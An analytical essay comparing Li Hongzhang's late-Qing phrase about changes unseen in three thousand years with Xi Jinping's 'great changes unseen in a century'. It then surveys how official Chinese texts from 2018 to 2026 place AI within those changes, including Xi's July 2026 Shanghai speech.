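# "Great changes unseen in a century": the late-Qing echo and China's official view of AI

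## The late-Qing phrase: changes unseen in three thousand years

Since 2017, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has described the present shift in world order as "great changes unseen in a century" (百年未有之大变局). The phrase recalls one from the 1870s, when Li Hongzhang, a statesman of the Qing, China's last imperial dynasty, wrote that the country faced a change unseen in three thousand years. Official Chinese texts count new technology, including artificial intelligence, among the forces behind the present changes, as Li did with steamships and telegraphs in his time.

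### From the Opium Wars to self-strengthening

Until the nineteenth century the Qing court treated foreign states as tributaries, whose envoys came to honour an emperor at the centre of civilisation. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor turned down a British request for a resident envoy, telling George III in an edict that China had no need of "your country's manufactures" (Teng and Fairbank, *China's Response to the West*, 1954).

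Britain broke this arrangement by force. The First Opium War (1839–42) began after a Qing commissioner destroyed the opium that British merchants were smuggling into Canton, and Britain won it with gunboats. The Treaty of Nanjing (1842) opened five ports to British trade and residence and gave Britain Hong Kong; other powers soon obtained similar terms. Foreigners in these treaty ports lived under the law of their own consuls, and the Qing government lost the right to set its own tariffs. The Second Opium War (1856–60) brought British and French troops into Beijing and established a permanent foreign diplomatic presence there. The Chinese call such agreements the "unequal treaties", and Teng and Fairbank date the era of these treaties from 1842 to 1943. They call the period from the First Opium War to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 the "century of humiliation". That name came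 later, but by 1861 the official adviser Feng Guifen was already writing that four nations had "shamefully humiliated" China.

Feng's remedy gave its name to self-strengthening, the Qing programme from about 1861 to 1895 to preserve the dynasty by adopting Western arms, ships and industry. In the extracts translated in *Proposals for Self-Strengthening*, he held that China had one thing to learn from the foreigners, "strong ships and effective guns", and that buying them was not enough. Unless the Chinese could make, repair and use such weapons, "they are still the weapons of others". The programme's largest early venture was the Jiangnan Arsenal, which grew out of an American machine shop in Shanghai that Li and a colleague took over in 1865. The arsenal made guns and ships and translated Western scientific books.

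Li (1823–1901) had come to this through civil war. He was a scholar in the capital until 1853, when he went home to raise militia against the Taiping rebels. He lost repeatedly, and in 1859 he joined the staff of Zeng Guofan, a general who was defeating them. *Li Hongzhang and Forty Years of the Late Qing* (*李鴻章與晚清四十年*, 2026) reproduces his report of May 1862 from Shanghai, where he had just landed with a new army and an imperial order to study the foreigners' nature and win them over. He reported that the British admiral had told him that foreign recruits drilled for six months before they fought, and that victory came from discipline as well as from guns. In a letter to Zeng the next year, after visiting British and French warships, he wrote only about the guns and his shame at the Chinese ones. From 1870 to 1895 he governed Zhili, the province around Beijing, and supervised trade and much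 of China's diplomacy in the northern ports.

### What Li wrote

A memorial was an official's report or request to the throne. It had to be short, because the emperor read so many, and it had to persuade. This matters for reading Li because his famous words come from two memorials asking for money. He had tried the idea earlier in a private letter.

| Date | Document | Li's words | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
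| about 1865 | Letter to Zhu Jiuxiang, an education official | 千古變局 | a changed situation of a thousand ages |
| 20 June 1872 | Memorial against ending steamship building | 三千餘年一大變局 | a great changed situation in more than three thousand years |
| 20 June 1872 | The same memorial, further on | 數千年來一大變局 | a great changed situation in several thousand years |
| 10 December 1874 | Memorial on coastal defence | 數千年來未有之變局 | a changed situation unseen in several thousand years |

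The shared term is *bianju* (變局), "changed situation", the late-Qing word for the new world that Western power and trade had forced on China. The table also shows why later writers mix up the versions. Li used both numbers in a single memorial, and "unseen" appears in 1874 but not in 1872. The form most people now quote, "a great changed situation unseen in three thousand years" (三千年未有之大變局), combines the number from the 1872 memorial with the "unseen" from the 1874 one. Shao Jian (2025), in *耳聽為虚,眼見為實*, an article on Qing travellers to the West, also blends versions, putting "several thousand years", "unseen" and "great" together in quotation marks to describe China after the Opium War.

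In his 1872 memorial, Li answered Song Jin, an official in Beijing who had proposed that the shipyards at Fuzhou and Shanghai stop building steamships because they cost too much. Li wrote that the Europeans had come from India to the South Seas and from there into China itself, and that peoples unknown to earlier histories were now at China's borders seeking trade. Their guns and steamships, he argued, let them do as they liked. He blamed the proposal to stop building on scholars who buried themselves in the classics and could not see the change. He said the state could save on everything except troops, coastal defences, gunnery and warships.

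The memorial's grandest sentence was borrowed from an 1864 letter by Wang Tao, a writer who had fled to Hong Kong. Sun Banghua (2001) quotes the letter in *西潮衝擊下晚清士大夫的變局觀*, a study of how scholar-officials understood the changed situation. The letter has the same image of unknown peoples knocking at the gate and the same picture of the whole globe, ninety thousand *li* across, converging on China. Its title shows that Wang drafted it for someone to present to the governor of Jiangsu, who was Li. The memorial replaces Wang's closing phrase, "a changed situation of heaven and earth", with the one about three thousand years.

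Shi's *On Li Hongzhang's Coastal Defense Measures Under the Sino-Japanese Conflict* recounts that Japanese troops landed on Taiwan in May 1874 and that the two governments settled only in October. Liu and Ye's *试论李鸿章的对日外交思想* (2003) says that Li had been the first to urge relations with Japan, and that the landing shook his hope of an alliance. The court then asked its senior officials how to defend the coast. Li replied that earlier dynasties had guarded the north-west against enemies of roughly their own strength, but the danger now lay along ten thousand *li* of sea, and foreigners traded and preached in the interior and were present in the capital. He wrote that steamships and telegraphs covered a thousand *li* in a moment, and that no fortress could withstand the new shells. He therefore added "a powerful enemy unseen in several thousand years" (數千年來未有之強敵) to the unseen situation.

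### A common idea

Li was neither the first nor the only person to speak this way. The historian Wang Ermin counted 81 people who used some form of it in writings of the period. Sun reports the same total but replaces one of Wang's Chinese authors, who was really the Welsh missionary Timothy Richard writing under a pen name, with the geographer Wei Yuan.

| Years | Writers |
|---|---|
| 1840s | 3 |
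| 1860–82 | 28 |
| 1884–98 | 49 |
| 1902 | 1 |

Twenty-six of the 81 were middle- or low-ranking officials, and another 24 were ordinary holders of examination degrees. The figures depend on whose writings survive, and the growth of newspapers must account for some of the rise. Still, the lack of examples from the 1850s is significant, because most scholar-officials had taken the Treaty of Nanjing for a lasting peace and changed their minds only after a second war. The peak came a decade or more after Li's memorials, between the war with France of 1884–85 and the reforms of 1898.

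Xu Jiyu, an official who handled foreign trade in Fujian and published a world geography at the end of the 1840s, was among the earliest. He noted that the islands of the South Seas, once small tributaries of China, had all become European ports, and called this "a great changed situation of past and present". Zheng Guanying, a merchant and reformer, wrote that dozens of Western states were demanding trade and the right to live inland, something not known "in more than three thousand years". The diplomat Zeng Jize said five thousand years in 1878, and Richard said four thousand in 1891. Three thousand years went back roughly to the Zhou dynasty, but they all used their figures loosely, to mean "in all our history".

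The first change was foreign force. Nomads had conquered China before, but the Chinese had eventually absorbed them or bought them off, and neither method worked on people who came by sea with better guns. The second change was trade, which Zheng considered central. Machines came to be seen as part of the change later. *From Fire-Wheel Boats to Cities on the Sea* (Day, 2015) describes how little the steamship impressed Chinese observers in the 1840s. Many took it for a variant of the old Chinese paddle-wheel boat, with fire in place of men on treadmills. In 1842 an admiral paid for eight oared "turtle boats" that were meant to bore through the hulls of British steamers, but all eight capsized and every man aboard died. By 1900 the steamship, the railway and the telegraph had become symbols of a new stage of human progress. Even Zuo Zongtang, Li's great rival at court, wrote shortly before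 his death that telegraph lines "have become indispensable in China", as the American minister reported in *Mr. Denby to Mr. Bayard* (1885).

The hardest part to accept was that China was not the centre of the world. When the Jesuit Matteo Ricci showed Chinese scholars a European map around 1600, they objected to China being off to one side, and he redrew it with China in the middle. Xu's drafts from two and a half centuries later show the belief weakening. An early version of his chapter on Britain uses *yi*, "barbarian", 21 times in about 2,400 characters; the final version, three times as long, never uses it. Zheng drew the same lesson from international law, under which each country had to regard itself as one among many. During the reforms of 1898, a reformer's son put the idea into a popular song, asking who lives in the middle if the earth is a ball.

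### Did the phrase imply a policy?

Li used the phrase to call for action as well as to lament. In his letter of the mid-1860s, he already asked how China could stand on its own unless it hurried to become rich and strong, and complained that the men in power did not know what age they lived in. He ended both memorials with requests for spending. Other people started from the same premise but reached different conclusions.

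Wang Xianqian, a scholar from Hunan, wrote in 1879 that a dozen countries were combining against China in a situation without precedent. He later became a determined opponent of the 1898 reforms. Sun attributes the difference between reformers and their opponents to attitudes to Western learning. Those who had taken in some foreign geography, law and science concluded that China must change, while those who had not saw only a new kind of invader. That fits Wang, but the explanation is nearly circular, because being open to Western learning is close to what it meant to support reform.

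People who agreed that the situation had changed and the old rules no longer held could still disagree about which new ones to adopt. Zuo Zongtang and Li both supported steamships, and Zuo had founded the Fuzhou shipyard. But in the debate of 1874–75 Zuo wanted money to reconquer Xinjiang in the far west, while Li would have given up that campaign to pay for coastal defence. The court tried to fund both. Wang Tao, whose sentence Li had borrowed, was complaining by about 1870 that the arsenals copied "the superficialities of the Western methods". He wanted to change the examinations, the army and the laws.

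### The defeat of 1894–95

In 1894 China and Japan went to war over Korea. Japan won on land and at sea, and under the Treaty of Shimonoseki (1895) it took Taiwan and a huge indemnity. The court made Li its scapegoat and removed him from his posts. The defeat was a shock, since the Qing navy ranked eighth in the world and Japan's eleventh, according to *海軍歷史人物介紹* (Gui and Miao, 2017), published in a Taiwanese naval journal. The war is central to the memory of the century of humiliation. For its 120th anniversary, Science and Technology Daily (2014), the newspaper of China's science ministry, called it a pain that would never leave Chinese hearts and a defeat that went against common sense.

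One explanation is that China had adopted too little technology too late. Quan Hansheng argued in 1954 that the Qing lacked modern weapons because it had failed to industrialise. *西學為用* (2025), a book on an official who worked in the new industries, recounts that Li learned from running arsenals that they depended on imported coal and steel, which a hostile power could cut off. China began moving into mining, railways and ironworks only in the 1870s, and was short of capital, managers and engineers.

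The rival explanation blames institutions and command. Thomas Kennedy writes in *The Arms of Kiangnan* (1978) that there was no overall plan before 1875 and that the arsenals were provincial ventures, which the court sometimes helped and sometimes obstructed. At sea, this produced competing regional squadrons. Li was the new navy's strongest patron but could not unify it. John Rawlinson, in *China's Struggle for Naval Development* (1967), suspects that Li's influence did the navy more harm than good because he was a rival to every other patron. Allen Fung found that Chinese troops on land were well equipped early in the war. They lost because the Japanese had trained better and brought more men to the major battles.

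Fung's evidence strongly suggests that a simple shortage of weapons doesn't explain the defeat, at least on land. At sea, the two explanations are hard to separate. Li's northern fleet had bought no major warship since 1888, and the Japanese ships were newer, faster and better supplied with quick-firing guns. This technological gap had opened because of decisions about money.

Both explanations assume that the programme failed, which Elman (2004) disputes in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*. He argues that the defeat changed how people saw the previous thirty years. Until 1895 the arsenals, shipyards, technical schools and translation bureaus had been spreading Western science and engineering, and the Qing was rebuilding an ocean-going navy of a kind China had not had for two centuries. After the defeat came what Fung calls a "witch-hunt" for inadequacies.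 Reformers needed the old programme to have failed so that they could argue for deeper political change, and even the missionaries who had helped translate the textbooks decided that Chinese civilisation was doomed. Yet some civilian ventures had done well. The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which Li sponsored in 1872 to check foreign control of shipping, was the largest shipping firm in China by 1876.

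Elman is persuasive about what the engineers learned. A lost war is a poor test of whether they had mastered their trade, and Japan's victory is as much evidence about Japan as about the arsenals. His defence of the programme is weaker by Li's own standard. In 1872 and 1874 Li asked for ships and guns so that China could hold its territory against an enemy it had never met before, and China failed to hold it in 1895.

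## What Xi Jinping's phrase means and how far it echoes Li Hongzhang

The modern phrase came out of the 2008 financial crisis. The American China scholar Rush Doshi (2021), in *Featured Excerpt from The Long Game*, traces one of its first uses to a 2009 essay by Yuan Peng, who led the American section of a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security. Yuan wrote that the United States faced a series of grave challenges "for the first time in the history of its hegemony", which were producing great changes unseen in a century. Most Chinese commentators still expected the United States to remain the only superpower, and the phrase appeared only a handful of times over the next few years, including in a 2012 interview with the diplomat Le Yucheng.

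### How it became official

Yang Jiechi, a state councillor and senior Chinese diplomat, revived the phrase in January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's first inauguration. In an essay on the Foreign Ministry's website, he wrote of great changes unseen since the end of the Cold War, "or even in a century", and added that political changes in "some countries" deserved attention. Doshi takes "some countries" to mean Britain and the United States, and infers that the Brexit vote and Trump's election had convinced Beijing that Western power was declining. The timing supports this reading, though Yang named neither country.

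Xi first used the phrase on 28 December 2017, in a speech to China's ambassadors. The official English version of Xi's *China's Diplomacy in the New Era* (2021) translates it as "momentous changes of a scale unseen in a century". He attributed the changes to economic growth outside the West, saying that many emerging and developing countries had grown fast since 2000, that power was becoming more balanced, and that the trend was irreversible.

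Six months later, at a Party conference on foreign affairs, he turned the phrase from a remark about the world into a guide for policy by pairing it with the claim that China was in its "best period of development since the advent of modern times". According to the main points in Xi's *Break New Ground in China's Major-Country Diplomacy* (2021), the two trends were growing together and affecting each other, and both helped Chinese diplomacy.

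Xi's tone later darkened. He had spoken of challenges as well as opportunities from the start, and as late as January 2021 he told officials that "time and momentum are on our side". In his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, he said that the great changes were accelerating, but he now listed them alongside the pandemic, protectionism and a backlash against globalisation. He warned that "external attempts to suppress and contain China may escalate at any time" and told the Party to prepare for "dangerous storms", though he also said that strategic opportunities existed alongside the risks. A glossary by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American project that translates and explains Party texts, attributes the shift to worsening relations with the United States and China's growing isolation.

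### What is changing

The fullest official definition is in a government white paper of September 2019, 《新时代的中国与世界》 ("China and the World in the New Era"). In the Chinese text, the greatest change is the collective rise of emerging markets and developing countries, "represented by China", which has fundamentally altered the international balance of power. The official English, in China Daily's *China and the World in the New Era* (2019), is milder, calling this only "one of the most notable changes". As evidence, the government cites IMF figures for output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. Emerging and developing economies overtook the advanced ones in 2008 and had 59% of the world total by 2018. English-language accounts often cite the white paper for the narrower claim that China's own rise is the greatest of the changes. Doshi quotes it that way, with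 an ellipsis after "China's rise".

Chinese scholars are blunter. Liu Rui (2021), in *马克思主义哲学视野中的世界百年未有之大变局*, reports that academics generally see the core of the great changes as a turn from "the West strong, the East weak" to "the East rising, the West declining". They see America's relative decline and China's rapid rise as its clearest signs. Officials may well agree, but the white paper puts China at the head of a large group and does not describe it as replacing anyone.

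The second part of the definition is global governance, meaning the rules and institutions through which states manage common affairs. The government argues in the white paper that Western powers have dominated world politics and the world economy since the Industrial Revolution, and that no country or bloc can now do so alone. In *Interpreting the World's "Greatest Changes in a Century"*, Wu (2018), a researcher at a Chinese foreign-policy foundation, explains the complaint behind this argument, which is that developed countries led by the United States made the post-war rules and still control the main organisations. He says that China wants to amend this order gradually, and that the Trump administration was the real "revisionist" because it was leaving treaties and blocking appointments of trade judges.

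In *China and the International System in the Context of the Great Changes*, Wei Ling, a Chinese scholar of Asian regional politics, goes further into what amending the order would involve. She rejects both usual Western labels for China, "revisionist" and "status quo" power, and says that China seeks a fair and fitting place in a system that changes along with it. Her example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed because the existing development banks could not meet the demand for infrastructure and were slow to reform. Some of the early Chinese plans caused controversy, so China adopted practices from those banks and soon became their partner. The example suits her argument, but it is an easy case because creating a new bank did not require any country to give up a seat in an existing one.

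Technology is the third part. The published main points of Xi's 2017 and 2018 speeches do not mention it, but the white paper describes science and technology as "the revolutionary force leading the great changes". The official English translation weakens this to "a leading force". The government also lists technology among the dangers, and there the English is stronger than the Chinese. In the English, artificial intelligence poses "visible threats to human lifestyles and even existence", while in the Chinese it poses challenges to the forms, activities and ethics of human life.

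### Which century?

"Unseen in a century" could mean that something similar last happened a hundred years ago, or that nothing similar has happened in the past hundred years. Chinese writers use it both ways.

In the first reading, the phrase refers back to the First World War. In 2019 two state think tanks asked six prominent scholars to explain it. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, which translated their papers, all six took it to refer to the war's aftermath, when the European empires weakened and the United States and the Soviet Union rose. A Peking University professor writing on the news site Huanqiu also goes back about a century, to the war and the October Revolution, which he says opened an age of "war and revolution".

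The Center's summary of the six is too simple. Wei's paper doesn't discuss the First World War at all. Yang Guangbin, another of the six, said that the "century" stood for 300 or 500 years. In the Center's translation of his paper, he measures the change by manufacturing. Western and non-Western countries each made half of the world's industrial goods in 1840, during the First Opium War. The Western share rose to 90% by 1980 and fell to 60% by 2010, and Yang expected it to reach 40% by 2050. He sees it as new that a non-Western country has joined a contest that had been limited to Western states since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

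Yuan Peng later took a similarly long view in a book whose title refers to changes unseen in 400 years. He counts three settlements that remade the world order: Westphalia, Versailles after the First World War, and Yalta at the end of the Second. He considers the present change the fourth and attributes it to population change, climate change, new technology and the movement of power from West to East. This sequence fits the phrase "unseen in a century" badly, because it includes Yalta as a comparable change less than a century earlier.

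The economist Justin Yifu Lin uses the second reading, though he starts from the eight powers that sent troops to Beijing in 1900: Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Russia, Japan and Austria-Hungary. In a 2023 lecture to Party and government officials, translated in Pekingnology's *Justin Yifu Lin on "profound changes unseen in a century"* (2023), he says these powers produced 50.4% of world output in 1900, measured at purchasing power parity. In 2000 the G8, with Canada in place of Austria-Hungary, still produced 47%, a fall of 3.4 percentage points in a hundred years. By 2018, the year from which Lin dates Xi's phrase, its share had fallen another 12.3 points to 34.7%. China's share rose 9.9 points between 2000 and 2018, from 6.9% to 16.8%, so Lin attributes about 80% of the G8's decline over that period to China.

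Lin's numbers fit the phrase better than Yuan's settlements do, because they show a long flat stretch followed by a break. But they are flat partly because he adds the eight countries together. The total doesn't show Britain losing first place to the United States, which is the kind of change that the scholars who start from the First World War have in mind.

The government has not settled how long the "century" is. In the white paper it looks back over "more than 100 years" of hot and cold war, but also over Western dominance since the Industrial Revolution, which is a much longer period. Huang and Hu, in *The "Changes Unseen in a Century"*, a Marxist study of long economic cycles, conclude that the century is "more of a general reference to time". This seems right, and the late-Qing writers were just as loose when they referred to thousands of years.

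### Why the Party keeps it vague

According to the Center for Strategic Translation, a Party slogan usually starts as a phrase that a senior leader introduces with a clear general sense but unclear details. Officials, propagandists and scholars then compete to attach their own ideas and priorities to it, and some of these end up in the official explanation. By 2022 a Chinese academic database held around 40,000 articles that discussed the "great changes".

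According to the Center, vagueness helps the Party in two ways. It gives local officials the room they need to adapt general instructions to their own conditions in a large and varied country. It also lets the leadership signal an aim to insiders without provoking the people who would oppose it. For example, "The international balance of power is changing" is easier to say to foreign governments than "America is declining".

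The six scholars at the 2019 seminar disagreed about what the "great changes" mean for China. Jin Canrong stressed the opportunities, while Zhu Feng focused on the dangers. Doshi quotes a separate essay in which Zhu warned that too much talk of a redistribution of power could make the "great changes" themselves "a new target for the West to attack China". All six accepted that the old order is crumbling, but the Center points out that scholars who want to influence policy have to fit their advice to what they take the Party's position to be. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would all have reached that view unprompted.

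This is an outsider's interpretation, based on how slogans generally work, and the phrase may not have been kept vague on purpose. Its vagueness was still useful, because Xi could apply the same words to the favourable conditions of 2018 and the storms of 2022 without having to announce that he had changed his mind.

### Is it an allusion to Li?

Doshi opens his account with Li's phrase and writes that Xi has "repurposed" it. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also says in its 2024 book *The Idea of China* that Xi's phrase echoes Li's.

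The wording is the best evidence for this. *对“百年之大变局”的分析与思考* (Zhang Yunling, 2019) quotes Xi's phrase as 百年未有之大变局, and the popular version of Li's is 三千年未有之大變局. Apart from the simplified characters, only the number of years differs. English readers can't see this because official translators have rendered Xi's phrase in several ways, none of which keeps *bianju*, the "changed situation" of the Qing memorials. Xinhua's *Xi urges breaking new ground in major country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics* (2018), for example, has "the most profound and unprecedented changes in a century". An educated Chinese listener would hardly miss the similarity, but would recognise the phrase from a popular saying, and Li was not the only one to use *bianju*.

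Evidence that Xi meant to invoke Li is much thinner. Li's name does not appear in the published main points of either speech or in the white paper's section on the great changes. Neither Wu nor the Center mentions him when explaining the phrase, and Doshi cites no text in which Xi makes the connection. The phrase had also been in use for eight years before Xi adopted it, so if anyone echoed Li deliberately, it was probably Yuan or one of his colleagues. Li may also be an awkward man for the Party to quote, since he signed the Treaty of Shimonoseki.

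Some Chinese scholars compare the late Qing with the present. *近代以来三次历史大变局与中华文明的衰而复振* (Yu Zuhua and Jiang Yang, 2021) describes three great changes in modern Chinese history. In the late Qing, the "celestial empire" became a poor, weak country that foreign powers bullied. In the early Republic, China was on the winning side in the First World War, but the peace conference handed Germany's rights in China to Japan. In the present change, China is approaching the centre of the world stage. The paper compares China's circumstances and doesn't show where Xi got his phrase. Official texts make a similar comparison without mentioning Li. Xi called the present China's best period since the start of "modern times", which in Chinese usage begin with the First Opium War, so he was comparing it with the age Li lived in.

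| | Li, 1872–74 | Xi and his government, 2017–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is rising | European powers and Japan | Emerging and developing countries, with China at their head |
| Who must adapt | China | Mainly the international order and the powers that dominate it |
| Technology | Steamships, telegraphs and guns, mostly in foreign hands | A force driving the changes, in which China claims to lead in several fields |
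| The speaker's position | Threatened, and asking for money | Confident of the direction, with growing warnings of danger |

Doshi says that Li's phrase evokes tragedy and Xi's evokes opportunity. This fairly describes China's position in the two periods, but it is less fair to Li, who was urging action and plainly thought China could still save itself. It also fits Xi's outlook in 2018 better than his outlook in 2022.

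The two men also differed in authority. Li was petitioning a court that could refuse him, while Xi was telling his own ambassadors how to see the world. In the same speech, Xi reminded them that the power to make foreign policy rests with the Party's Central Committee, which he leads.

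## Where official Chinese texts place AI in these changes

The 2019 white paper described technology as a force leading the great changes and listed AI among the dangers. Other texts variously present AI as a cause of the great changes, something that speeds them up, a field in which states compete or make rules, or a danger to humanity as a whole. The choice matters because a government that sees AI as a source of national power will want to lead in it, but leading would not protect it from a danger to everyone. Several of the texts leave out Xi's phrase and use only "new round of technological revolution", the official term for the current wave of technology.

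### 2018: a race to win

The Politburo, made up of the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, regularly hears lectures from invited experts. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that these study sessions also send signals to lower officials and build consensus. The published report of a session therefore serves partly to instruct those officials.

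At a Politburo meeting on AI on 31 October 2018, Xi said the technology was leading the current technological revolution and had a "lead goose" effect, which Huanqiu explains as a reference to the bird that breaks the wind for the flock. According to CCAS's *POLITBURO MEETING ON AI*, a summary by an Indian research centre, he also said that AI would have "profound and far-reaching effects on the international political economic structure", which makes it a cause of change in the world order. He then treated AI as a field of competition, saying that faster development would help China win "the initiative in international technological competition". His closest wording in this summary to "great changes unseen in a century" is "profound changes" in the external environment. CCAS's own interpretation is that this refers to American restrictions on Chinese technology purchases and investments.

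Five days earlier, the standing committee of the national legislature had heard a lecture from Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called AI "the new high ground in strategic competition". He told the legislators that an "angel camp" expected AI to bring a fourth industrial revolution, while a "devil camp" thought it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He sided with neither. He said general AI was still in its starting phase, and most of the problems he described concerned law, ethics and privacy. CCAS's *NPC STANDING COMMITTEE HAS STUDY SESSION ON AI* reports that he advised China to develop its own core technologies and export them to developing countries. Tan was an adviser, so his lecture is not evidence of what the leadership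 had decided.

### Two scholars on technology as a cause

Jin Canrong, the Renmin University scholar who stressed the opportunities at the 2019 seminar, goes furthest in treating technology as the cause of the changes. In a paper translated by the Center for Strategic Translation as *The Uncertainty of the International Situation and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he starts by claiming that Britain and the United States created the first three industrial revolutions (steam, electricity and computers) and therefore came to dominate world politics and the world economy, including the language, the financial system and the standards of each industry. He argues that emerging countries have a chance in the fourth revolution, so the West can no longer count on the productive base behind that dominance. Jin writes that this may be the "fundamental basis" (根本依据) for Xi's phrase.

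AI was only one of his five fields, along with new materials, genetic engineering, quantum engineering and new energy. He gave as much attention to 5G mobile networks, because China was already ahead if 5G counted as the fourth revolution. Across the five fields, he put the United States in the top tier and China in the second, with Europe and Japan. He expected China to rise out of the second tier within ten years, after which the contest would be between China and the United States. He was right about AI, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the two countries as the main driving forces of frontier AI.

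Jin calls the participation of both East and West "a great change unseen in five centuries". The number fits poorly, because the first industrial revolution began about 250 years ago and Japan, an Eastern country that Jin ranks beside Europe, industrialised in the nineteenth century. His argument is really about China joining the contest.

Zhang Yunling's 2019 article gives AI several roles in these changes. He lists three great shifts, in the balance of power, the model of economic development and technology, and includes AI and the internet of things in the third. He writes that AI can replace human intelligence, whereas earlier machines replaced muscle. Its advantages may become concentrated in a few countries and companies, creating a new structure of power, although the networks it needs could also draw in more countries. Zhang expects competition to get worse as leading countries try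 to block latecomers, citing the Trump administration's treatment of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He also lists lost jobs and intelligent weapons among the dangers, and wants binding international rules with a body to enforce them.

### 2025 and 2026: self-reliance and rising concern

The Politburo held its next session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In the official report, printed in China Youth Daily (2025), Xi said that AI was profoundly changing how people work and live. He admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and told officials to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI. He said China had to produce its own advanced chips and basic software to "seize the lead".

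The rest of the report, in Guizhou Daily (2025), covers risks "never encountered before" and the laws, monitoring and emergency systems meant to contain them. Xi also called AI a potential "international public good" and promised help for the Global South, meaning developing countries. The report presents AI mainly as a field in which China competes and wants to help write the rules. It doesn't use the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" or repeat the 2018 claim that AI will alter the international structure.

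In January 2026 Xi told officials at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which also describes AI as a core pillar of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–30). TechRadar says that in the plan's strategy AI is both a tool for modernising industry and "a point of pressure in competition with the United States". This again links AI to competition, though the mention of the United States is a foreign outlet's interpretation.

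Xi spoke more openly about national power in his speech to China's scientists on 8 July 2026. He said the technological revolution was changing "the world's development landscape" and that technological strength was increasingly the core of a country's competitiveness. He wanted China to have more say in international rules. He also said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

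He did not use the phrase in that speech, but he used it nine days later in front of foreign guests. This is a small sample, and he had also used the phrase at home, in his 2022 report to the Party Congress. Still, it suggests that the phrase belongs mainly to foreign affairs, where he first used it, and is not needed in domestic technology policy.

### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, China's largest annual event for the AI industry, on 17 July 2026. It was his first in-person appearance there since the conference began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*). The official English text of the speech is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026).

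Xi began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States, where scientists proposed the idea of AI. He then said that the steam engine had brought industrial civilisation, electricity had lit up modern society and the internet had connected the world, and that each had caused a leap in economic and social development. He didn't say that each had produced a new leading power, which is the point that matters most to Jin.

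Xi then said that today "major changes unseen in a century are accelerating across the world," that the technological revolution was also advancing faster, and that innovation in AI was more active than ever before. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), these three statements are parts of one sentence, separated only by commas, with no word for "because" or "therefore" connecting them. The sentence leaves open whether AI causes the great changes, speeds them up or just happens at the same time. A state television report the next day, reproduced by Fudan University, described the great changes as part of the "backdrop" to the conference.

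Xi called AI an "accelerator" when discussing the world economy and its shift from old sources of growth to new ones. None of the official texts discussed here states outright that AI speeds up the great changes, though that is easy to infer from the Shanghai speech.

The Chinese text also shortens the phrase to 百年变局, which drops "great" and "unseen", though the official translators restore "unseen". The short form keeps *bianju*, the late-Qing "changed situation", but sounds less like the popular version of Li's words.

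In most of the speech, Xi treated AI as a field for common rules. He called for open-source technology, respect for different civilisations and a global framework based on consensus, and objected to "overstretching the national security concept". He also wanted AI to remain "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five specialists, Rebecca Arcesati says that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal used the term in a wider sense that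 included preserving human judgement and power.

### "New historical injustice"

Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI" (新的历史不公) at the end of his passage on global governance. He did not define the phrase, but the same sentence calls for helping the Global South build its capacities and close the "AI and digital divides", which suggests he meant poorer countries being shut out of the technology.

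A later essay in the theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), repeats the expression and describes the divide more fully. It cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. It says many developing countries lack computing power, data in their own languages, and influence over the agenda and technical standards, so they have to adapt to other countries' rules. The figures suit China's case because they count its models in the remaining 13%, which groups China with countries that have no models. Johanna Costigan remarks in the DigiChina forum that China's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming harder to sustain.

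Xi made three offers to developing countries:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years
- centres for applying AI, to be developed with six groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- a Chinese AI weather-warning system, called MAZU, for 30 countries

He also welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as an answer to the "call of the Global South". Fortune (2026) reports that outsiders saw the organization as a response to the United States.

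The offers are modest. If China divided the training places equally among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, each would get about eight a year. Xi's list doesn't include computing power, which Qing Yuan calls one of the worst shortages. The larger offer may be China's open-source models, which anyone can already download. Kendra Schaefer, another of the DigiChina specialists, sees their popularity as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She thinks the new organisation is more attractive than China's earlier attempts of this kind, but wants to see a wider range of countries join before she is convinced.

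Feng Guifen's 1861 warning that bought weapons "are still the weapons of others" also applies to countries that use China's open AI models. Users can inspect and modify an open model, so it comes closer to meeting Feng's standard than a gunboat bought from abroad, but a country without computing power still can't build its own model.

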